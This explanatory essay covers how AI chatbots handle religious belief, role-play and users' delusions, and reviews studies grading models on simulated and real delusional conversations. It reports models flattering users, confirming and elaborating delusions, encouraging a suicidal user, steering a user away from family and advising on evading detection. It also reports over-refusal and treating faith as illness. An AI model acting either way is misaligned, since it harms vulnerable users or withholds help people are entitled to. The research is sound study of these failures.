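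The test helps less in a long conversation. Suppose Helen spends two hours asking about angel numbers. The assistant begins its answers with "people who follow angel numbers believe" but later drops the phrase. By the fortieth answer, it is telling her that 3:33 means her guides want her to speak up. Every answer is accurate within the framework, but Helen may have stopped noticing that there is one. Repeating the phrase each time would be tiresome and perhaps insulting. The assistant could use it again whenever she moves from asking about the numbers to asking about her own life, because that is when the difference between describing a belief and endorsing it begins to affect what she does.

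Saved memories make this harder. The October 2026 Spec has new guidance on using past chats. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, and work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This works well when the assistant remembers that someone is vegetarian. But if it remembers that Helen likes angel numbers, and she asks a week later why she keeps waking at 3:33, it might give her the angelic explanation without mentioning the memory. Her new question doesn't refer to any belief system, so the assistant should talk about sleep.

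A user can also ask the assistant to stop presenting both sides. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user who has grown increasingly frustrated over a long conversation writes, "I don't want to hear about both sides!" The approved reply agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. This is sensible in an argument about taxes, but someone who believes in a secret mission could send the same message. Objectivity is a user-level rule, so they would be entitled to switch it off, and the assistant would then have only the guidance on delusions to rely on. It would have to tell a strong opinion from a delusion, which is difficult even for clinicians.

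An answer can be dangerous even when it is clear which framework it assumes. According to the constitution passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Claude should be careful with questions about alternative medicine, and Anthropic bases this more on avoiding harm than on honesty. If someone with chest pain asks what a homeopath would recommend, an accurate answer would be honest but could delay a call for an ambulance. ChatGPT's advice to Torres about his pills would have been just as dangerous if it had begun, "Within the theory of the Breakers."

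### Fiction that the user has come to believe

A novelist could ask an assistant to write a scene in which an accountant is told by a stranger that he is a soul planted in a false world to wake the others. The assistant should write it, even if the stranger's lines match what ChatGPT told Torres almost word for word. OpenAI told its models in the 2025 Spec to help with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view, and the stranger's lines are performative in Anthropic's terms.

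The two companies' standards may diverge when a user starts a role-play knowing that it is one and gradually stops recognizing it as one. OpenAI allowed the assistant to say untrue things where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", and a reasonable user who had set up a game about Breakers wouldn't expect it. Anthropic's standard for a performative assertion requires that both sides understand what is going on. Once this particular user takes the character at its word, the assistant's statements no longer qualify, even if the role-play would be obvious to somebody else. Anthropic's standard protects the user better, but it requires the model to judge what the user is thinking, while OpenAI's can largely be applied to the text. OpenAI's guidance on delusions supplies much of the missing protection, provided that the model notices the change.

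The assistant often has clues about whether the user is still writing fiction. The user may ask the character about medicines the user really takes, report quitting a real job, or give the hero the user's own name and address. None of these is proof, since novelists also borrow from their lives. The assistant can step out of the story and ask, "Are we still writing, or are you asking about yourself?" The question will mildly annoy a novelist, but a user who answers that it was never just a story needs the reply that Helen got.

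If Helen had ended her conversation with "Pretend you're an angel and tell me I was sent," the request would have looked like role-play, but her earlier messages would still suggest that she wanted a real answer. The assistant could offer to write the scene about an invented woman. That change would matter little to Helen if she wants a story, but if she says the scene has to be about her, that would suggest she wants confirmation that she was sent.

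According to its release notes, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. Under these principles, the model refuses immersive role-play that involves self-harm, sex or violence. A role-play about a secret mission involves none of these at first, so the model would have to keep checking whether any of them had come up.

### Chatbots that speak as sacred figures

Developers can build apps in which a model speaks as a saint, a prophet or a god. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, give it another name and personality. Operators can't have it claim to be human when somebody sincerely asks, give people false information that could deceive them, or use deceptive tactics that could harm them. OpenAI also gives developers wide freedom. In one of its 2025 examples, a developer has the assistant argue against affirmative action to users who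 may not know about the instruction. A developer could presumably also have it speak as St Paul, but the root rule about real-world ties would still apply, so the persona couldn't encourage users to drop their friends.

In the best-known experiment, St Peter's Chapel, a Catholic church in Lucerne, Switzerland, had an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months in 2024. Visitors sat in the booth, spoke to a face on a screen in any of about 100 languages, and heard answers based on the New Testament and other religious texts. The church ran the project, called *Deus in Machina*, with a local university, and said that this was not confession. Visitors had to confirm that they were talking to an avatar at their own risk, and were told not to reveal personal information.

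About a thousand people tried the avatar, and roughly two thirds of the 230 or so who gave feedback said it had been a spiritual experience. A local journalist found some of the answers trite and repetitive. Some Catholics objected to the use of a confessional, and some Protestants to the image of Jesus. Peter Kirchschläger, a theological ethicist at the University of Lucerne, thought people are better than machines at pastoral care and should keep doing it themselves. The chapel's theologian, Marco Schmid, was pleased with the experiment but wouldn't have made it permanent, because the church couldn't be sure what the avatar would say and he thought the responsibility would be too great.

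The chapel took precautions that an app can't easily copy. Visitors had to go there in person, conversations were short, other people were waiting, and staff stayed nearby. Someone with a Jesus app on their phone can talk to it all night and may have clicked past the notice months ago.

Explaining within a framework is also much harder for a chatbot playing a sacred character. A teacher can say what Christians believe about being chosen, but a chatbot in the role of Jesus has to say "I" and "you". In the Gospel of John, Jesus tells his disciples, "You did not choose me, but I chose you." If a lonely visitor asks why he is alive, the chatbot could quote this verse accurately, in character and in keeping with Christian teaching. Christians have long applied the verse to believers in general, but the visitor would hear Jesus say it to him, in his own language, in answer to his question.

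A developer could reduce the risk by having the character talk about scripture in the third person, or by using a narrator who reads the Gospels aloud and discusses them. Many users would find this less moving, and it would lose much of what the Lucerne visitors valued. A developer who keeps the first person should at least have the program drop the role when a user asks whether he was chosen: "I'm a computer program speaking as Jesus, and I can't tell you that. I can show you the passage and how churches have interpreted it. Is there a priest or a friend you could talk to about why you're asking?"

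## How AI models respond in tests

A model can follow its developer's rules in its first reply and stop following them by its hundredth. To find out how often this happens, researchers have given models conversations that had already gone wrong and graded what the models wrote next.

### A long conversation about simulation

The test closest to Eugene Torres's case is in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, one researcher talked to ChatGPT as "Lee", an invented man who was depressed, had withdrawn from other people and often felt detached from reality. The team drew on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients.

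Over 116 turns, Lee's interest in simulation theory grew into a delusion, and a general claim became a personal revelation, as it had for Torres. After 50 turns, he and the chatbot were discussing his odd perceptions as possible signs of the simulation. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself Anima, claiming to be conscious and helping him keep a log of evidence. Lee by then believed he was an administrator who could edit reality.

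The team then tested five other models on this conversation, presenting the chatbot's replies as each model's own. In each test, the model received none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by one new message from Lee. Every model received twelve of these messages at all three lengths and four more only after the full conversation. In the messages, Lee raised topics such as stopping his psychiatric medicine, hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist, cutting off his family and recruiting followers.

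Human raters, who didn't know which model wrote each reply, scored 195 of the 200 replies for several kinds of behaviour, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). The risk score averages the ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, giving advice based on it and making misleading claims about AI, such as claiming to be conscious. The safety score averages the ratings for challenging the delusion, showing concern, directing Lee to outside help and calming the conversation.

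| Model | Risk | Safety | With a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, and was 2.47 after 116 |
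| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 |

The same conversation therefore made GPT-4o and Gemini more dangerous and made Claude and GPT-5.2 more protective. GPT-5.2's replies suggest that it became more protective because the longer conversation gave it more evidence about Lee's state of mind. When it saw only Lee's claim to be an administrator, it treated the claim as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. Nicholls and colleagues consider this too permissive, though a novelist could have sent the same message. After 50 turns, GPT-5.2 refused to help Lee design experiments to test the simulation and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. GPT-4o continued the story from the earlier turns.

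The comparison is based on 12 messages with one reply each. The team repeated two of the tests five times. Claude took the same stance every time, and Grok gave a similarly harmful answer in four of its five new replies. The longer history also contained more extreme material, so the effect isn't due to length alone.

### Arguing inside the story

GPT-4o mostly accepted what Lee told it. When he wondered at the end of the full history whether he was unwell, it assured him that "the glitches are real". Its replies averaged 2.13 for accepting the delusion and 1.44 for adding to it.

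Grok averaged 2.49 and 2.08. With no conversation history, it answered Lee's claim to be an administrator with "Sync verified: 100%" and advised him on recruiting followers and avoiding detection. It seemed to respond to the genre of a message, answering science fiction with more science fiction. In its brief reasoning before an answer, Grok sometimes noted that the user appeared to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was.

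Nicholls and colleagues suspect that a model that accepts whatever the user says is most dangerous for someone who already leans towards a delusion. They think a model that adds to the story could also draw in someone who had no such belief, because the model supplies most of it. In the published excerpts, ChatGPT added the Breakers to Torres's story.

Both failures can occur without praise. All five models gave little praise, and several of the most harmful replies contained none. Those replies continued the conversation as if the delusion were true. Training a model only to stop flattering people could therefore leave the main problem in place.

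Gemini 3 Pro focused more on what Lee might do. It often tried to keep him safe without questioning his story, which Nicholls and colleagues call harm reduction within the frame. When he wanted to stop taking his mood stabilisers, it urged him to stay on them, but the reason it gave was that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. When he concluded that the simulation had only one player, it defended the reality of other people by giving him a new personal revelation. It told him that they were real but "not currently being rendered at full consciousness resolution for you", and that the simulation was putting all its resources into Lee and Gemini.

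To see why this approach fails, consider how Lee might have reasoned about his pills:

1. The glitches are real signs of the simulation.
2. The pills make them harder to notice.
3. So he should stop taking the pills.

Gemini accepted the first step and disputed only the second. If Lee noticed fewer glitches the following week, he would have grounds to reject its advice, and he would still believe everything else. Nicholls and colleagues cite the psychologist Brendan Maher, who argued that people with delusions often reason soundly from a false premise. Once a model has confirmed the premise, a dangerous action can follow logically. The person's safety then depends on accepting the model's account of imaginary rules, and he may decide that account is wrong. When Lee sent a message that hinted at suicide, GPT-4o and Grok encouraged him, and Gemini objected only in terms of the simulation.

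Gemini gave a better answer to the same message when it had no conversation history. It recommended involving the prescriber and warned that a sense of seeing patterns others miss can be an early sign of a crisis. This weakens a defence someone might make of its original method, that it was the quickest way to keep a man on his medicine that night. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, Gemini acknowledged that it had reinforced Lee's delusions and built them into a system.

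The story also gave Gemini reasons to keep other people away. Lee asked for help with a letter explaining the simulation to his family. Gemini refused, saying they might have him medicated or locked up and so "threaten the node", meaning Lee. GPT-5.2 refused to present the simulation as fact, but offered a different letter that included the line "I'm not okay trying to carry this by myself anymore."

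Even Claude, when given the full conversation history, argued with Lee without disputing his story in a few replies. While discouraging him from gathering followers, it told him, "I'm not saying the awakening isn't real."

### Correcting earlier agreement

An assistant that has agreed with someone for 116 turns can't just start disagreeing. Lee might feel betrayed, or decide that the simulation had interfered with the assistant. ChatGPT gave Torres a similar explanation for the warning message he had seen.

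Claude would usually interrupt the conversation with some version of "Lee, I need to pause here" and tell him that what he was reporting was a symptom rather than a discovery. It would say that it wasn't conscious and wasn't Anima. Then it would admit its part in building the story and ask him to turn to other people, while assuring him that it wasn't abandoning him. GPT-5.2 was more formal but made similar admissions. It told Lee that it should have redirected him much more firmly earlier, and added, "That's on me, and I'm sorry for that."

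The models were apologising for replies that another model had written. A similar situation can arise in real use, when a company replaces the model behind an app while a user is in the middle of a long conversation. To that user, the old and new replies come from the same assistant.

GPT-5.2 sometimes described the earlier exchange as metaphor or philosophical exploration instead. Lee had taken it literally, with the chatbot's encouragement, so this description could make him doubt his memory. Nicholls and colleagues think a plain admission is more credible, though they haven't tested either approach on real users.

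An admission can also go wrong. ChatGPT made one to Torres, but it gave him a new mission. A safer correction withdraws the claim without replacing it: "I told you that you were an administrator. I had no evidence for that, and I shouldn't have said it." The assistant can add that Lee's fear is real and that somebody close to him ought to know about it, which gives him something to do without making him important to the fate of the world.

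After the full history, Claude's corrections were also very warm, with its replies averaging 2.80 out of 3, the highest warmth score in the study. Warmth may make a correction easier to accept, but it may also strengthen an already excessive attachment. The study can't show which effect is larger.

### Noticing distress without acting on it

Lee was both distressed and deluded, so his conversation can't show which of the two was harder for a model to handle. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues separated them by simulating conversations in pairs. They used an AI model to create 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Another model played each user for 16 turns. The user became steadily more distressed until the last four turns, when they were at risk of harming themselves or somebody else.

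Each conversation had two versions, one in which the user was only distressed and one in which the user also had a delusion. The delusion involved emotional dependence on an AI, a belief that an AI was sentient or godlike, or a spiritual or messianic revelation. The team generated 4,200 conversations with six chatbots and had another model grade them. Its safety grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

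When users had delusions, fewer than 5% of the replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed them to any degree. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller models. Anyone can download these four open-weight models and build an app on them. When users were only distressed, the figure was below 6% for every model.

When the team asked the weaker models to assess the user's distress during the last four turns, the models reported moderate distress at least 88% of the time, whether or not the user had a delusion. But they often failed to act on it. OLMo-3-7B directed the user to outside help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and only 22% of those with one.

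The main cause seems to have been accepting the user's premises, not sympathy. In conversations about delusions, models that kept accepting those premises were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In the other conversations, models that did this were slightly more likely to suggest it (0.26). Aquilina and colleagues propose that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the model to step outside the story later. This is still a hypothesis, but Gemini's replies to Lee fit it.

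Of the three themes, models handled spiritual and messianic delusions worst, both in confirming beliefs and in reinforcing harm. This is a reason to test such delusions more thoroughly, because Lee's story was about a simulation and had little religion in it.

The team also tried to improve the four weaker models with extra instructions. Assessing the user's distress before each reply did not make the models confirm fewer delusions. Confirmation fell significantly only when the models checked for delusional beliefs and then wrote themselves a recommendation on how to respond. Even then, they offered less help than in conversations without delusions.

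### Replaying real conversations

Real users are less predictable than fictional ones. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) based *DelusionEval* on chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm. The logs came from the collection that Moore's earlier study had searched for signs of delusion. They picked 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

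After each user message, a new model wrote its own reply to the real conversation so far, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the reply showed the behaviour being tested. The team never added these replies to the conversation, so each model always continued from what the original chatbot had written. For three of the behaviours, the table gives the share of replies that showed each one.

| Model | Endorsing a delusion | Attributing grand significance, for example to the user's ideas | Metaphysical themes |
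|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.1% | 80.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 85.3% |
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.8% | 92.6% |

The percentages are high partly because the team chose conversations that had gone badly. This choice also exaggerates the improvement over the original chatbot. The original replies, most of them written by GPT-4o, endorsed a delusion 85.4% of the time. When GPT-4o was run again on the same conversations, it did so in 36.7% of its replies, but some of that drop would be expected from the selection alone. The original chats may also have included saved memories or hidden instructions that made the replies worse.

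The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is still large, and selection can't explain it, because both models faced the same conversations. Moore and colleagues advise against ranking companies by these figures, since the companies' models came out at different times. The judging method agreed with human labels about 78% of the time, so small differences mean little.

The figures for metaphysical themes are harder to interpret, because an assistant can discuss metaphysics without affirming anything about the user. Moore and colleagues count metaphysical themes as delusional behaviour, and these themes make up most of GPT-5.4's score in that category. A developer who tried to reduce this figure to zero might end up with a model that avoided the subject.

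In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the Chinese model Qwen3.5 often justified its answers by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In a conversation about whether AI is sentient, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was "alive" within the narrative. The original conversation came from someone who had reported psychological harm and was not writing fiction.

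### Whether a longer history helps

*DelusionEval* and the Lee experiment seem to give conflicting results on long conversations. GPT-5.2 became safer when it was given more of Lee's history, but GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, became less safe when Moore and colleagues gave it more of the real conversation. Each additional 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered its rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. These estimates account for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

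Both results could be right. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came between no history and 50 turns, when it first had evidence that Lee was in trouble. Moore and colleagues added messages to conversations that already contained up to 20, so GPT-5.4 may have had that evidence from the start, and the extra messages may mainly have given it more of the story to continue. Claude's safety score for Lee also slipped between 50 and 116 turns, although it stayed high. Some history may help a good model recognise a crisis, while hundreds of further messages gradually make it more likely to agree with the user. But the two teams also used different models, conversations and graders, so this is only one possible explanation.

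Nobody should assume that a model which did well with Lee would have held out against Torres's 2,000 pages.

### Why tests of ChatGPT disagree

Psychiatrists have also tested ChatGPT with single messages. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* in JAMA Psychiatry. They wrote 79 messages expressing unusual thoughts, suspicion, grandiosity, disturbed perception or disorganised speech, using a standard interview for psychosis risk as a guide. They paired each with a control message of similar length and style but no psychotic content. In August 2025, they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, each in a fresh session. Clinicians who didn't know which version had answered rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

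Every version of ChatGPT gave worse replies to psychotic messages, but articles about the study report different figures for the free version. Dolan's article is titled *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026), while Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives a figure of 43. The study's analysis of all three versions together gave an odds ratio of 25.84 for the free version, and its analysis of the free version alone gave 43.37, with a confidence interval from 18 to 113.

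An odds ratio of 26 also doesn't mean that bad replies were 26 times as common. If 10% of the replies to control messages were less than fully appropriate, the odds of such a reply would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 26 gives odds of 26 to 9, or a probability of about 74%, so bad replies would be a little over seven times as common.

In a further analysis, models were more likely to reply inappropriately to grandiose and disorganised messages than to messages expressing other delusional ideas. Many personal revelations are grandiose, so models may be more likely to respond inappropriately to them too.

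When the team analysed each version separately, the odds ratio was 14.15 for GPT-4o and 9.08 for the paid version of GPT-5. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and co-author Amandeep Jutla told Dolan that the two versions did not differ statistically. But overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally safe, and longer tests have shown a clear difference.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each for *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, with another model playing the user. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. A single reply may not show a difference like this, because the harm accumulates only as a model keeps going along with the user.

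Kirgis and colleagues also compared the app with the API, the connection that software developers use and most researchers test through. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times more often in the app. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. When the team tested the same version through the API two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Nicholls and colleagues used an API, so their scores may not match what app users saw, even at the time.

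Such results also go out of date quickly. Moore and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Aquilina and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, but all three companies had released newer models by the end of 2026. Readers therefore can't use the findings to choose a safe assistant today, but the findings do show that training can greatly reduce the problem and that some companies had done much more about it than others.

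### Prophets among Claude's users

Claude did well with Lee and in the paired conversations, but it has confirmed personal revelations for real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them individually. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, and rated it severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

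The study found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The method then grouped similar cases and summarised each group. In one group, users said that they were prophets, shamans, chosen ones or God, and Claude agreed in phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". The users returned for more confirmation and built more elaborate identities on each answer. The summary of this group resembles the Torres transcript, though the two involve models from different companies.

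The 0.076% figure measures something different from OpenAI's similar estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI counted people who might be ill, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude behaved badly. Their denominator also includes conversations about software, which make up around 40% of Claude's use.

The rate therefore doesn't show how often Claude agrees when someone like Lee claims to be a prophet. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the severe cases involved such claims. The same overall rate would then mean that Claude confirmed about three quarters of the claims if they appeared in one conversation in 1,000, but fewer than 4% if they appeared in one in 50.

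In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People seem to like having their beliefs confirmed, at least at the time. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it added users' ratings to its training. Sharma and colleagues also found that an automated scorer trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred distorting answers.

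Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed. Less often, it interpreted tarot cards or used other kinds of divination. Some of those cases may have been harmless, because the method probably can't always distinguish explaining what a card means to tarot readers from making a prediction about the user's life.

### Tests of needless alarm

A model could score very well in most of these studies by treating any mention of God or simulation as a symptom. Nicholls, Moore, Aquilina and their colleagues looked for models that agreed too much and did not count how often a model alarmed a healthy believer.

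In *DelusionEval*, models refused to answer in 5.4% of cases overall but in 18.4% of those chosen for metaphysical themes, the highest rate for any behaviour. This suggests that models are quick to refuse when a conversation turns to metaphysics, though some refusals may have been reasonable, since all the conversations came from people who had reported harm.

When Aquilina and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B check for delusions before replying, it wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from distressed users who had no delusions. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the messages that did express a delusion. Of the two safest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2.

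The JAMA Psychiatry study included control messages to test for needless alarm. According to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, the clinicians rated most replies to these messages as completely appropriate. But the messages were neutral, so the ratings don't show how ChatGPT would respond to a healthy Pentecostal who writes that God spoke to her.

Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) come closer to this question in *FaithfulBench*. They wrote 555 dilemmas based on respected texts from seven religious traditions and secular philosophy, and asked five models for advice. Two AI judges, one of which was also among the five models tested, scored each answer from −1 (advice that goes against the user's own tradition) to +1 (advice that a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). The user then pushed back once, and the judges scored the conversation again.

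When users didn't mention their religion, the models tended to answer like secular therapists, presenting religious rulings as options and guilt as a feeling to get rid of. The average score was below zero for the two traditions with the most binding rules. Adding one sentence saying that the user practised the faith raised the score for Sunni Islam by half a point. The models could apparently draw on the tradition's teachings but didn't check whether they mattered to the user. A chaplain would find that out early by asking a few questions about faith and community.

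Models gave better first answers when users stated their religion, but often still gave way later in the conversation. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra advised a practising Catholic about a dying father in line with Church teaching and received the highest score. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it gave a secular answer and received the lowest. Kadous and colleagues count this as a failure, but an assistant that answers the question an adult has asked may be showing respect.

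*FaithfulBench* measures whether advice fits a religion, not whether a model mistakes religion for illness. A model could give advice that clergy would approve of and still refer every devout user to a helpline. Researchers could test for this mistake directly by borrowing the method of paired conversations. One user might say that God has made him a prophet, that he hasn't slept since Sunday and that he must leave the hospital tonight. The other would use the same words about God, but say that his congregation has called him a prophet for years and that he sleeps well. A good model would respond differently to the two men, and researchers could count how often a model treats faith as illness and how often it misses signs of illness.

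### What happens to the people

All of these tests grade replies, and a reply that clinicians approve of may not help the person who reads it. Claude asked Lee to call a friend, but Lee was not a real person. Nicholls and colleagues don't know how often real users would follow such advice or switch to a chatbot that agreed with them.

In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The user might, for instance, have acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. They regard this figure as a minimum, because people who act on an answer and later regret it may never return to report it.

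*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of a large American medical provider for patients whose psychosis had worsened through conversations with AI. Such cases were most common among people in a first episode of psychosis, and many appeared after the release of GPT-4o. The study can't show that the chatbot caused the decline, and it found only cases in which a clinician had learned about the conversations and recorded them. The researchers recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients about AI use, and that future studies follow patients over time with access to their chat logs.
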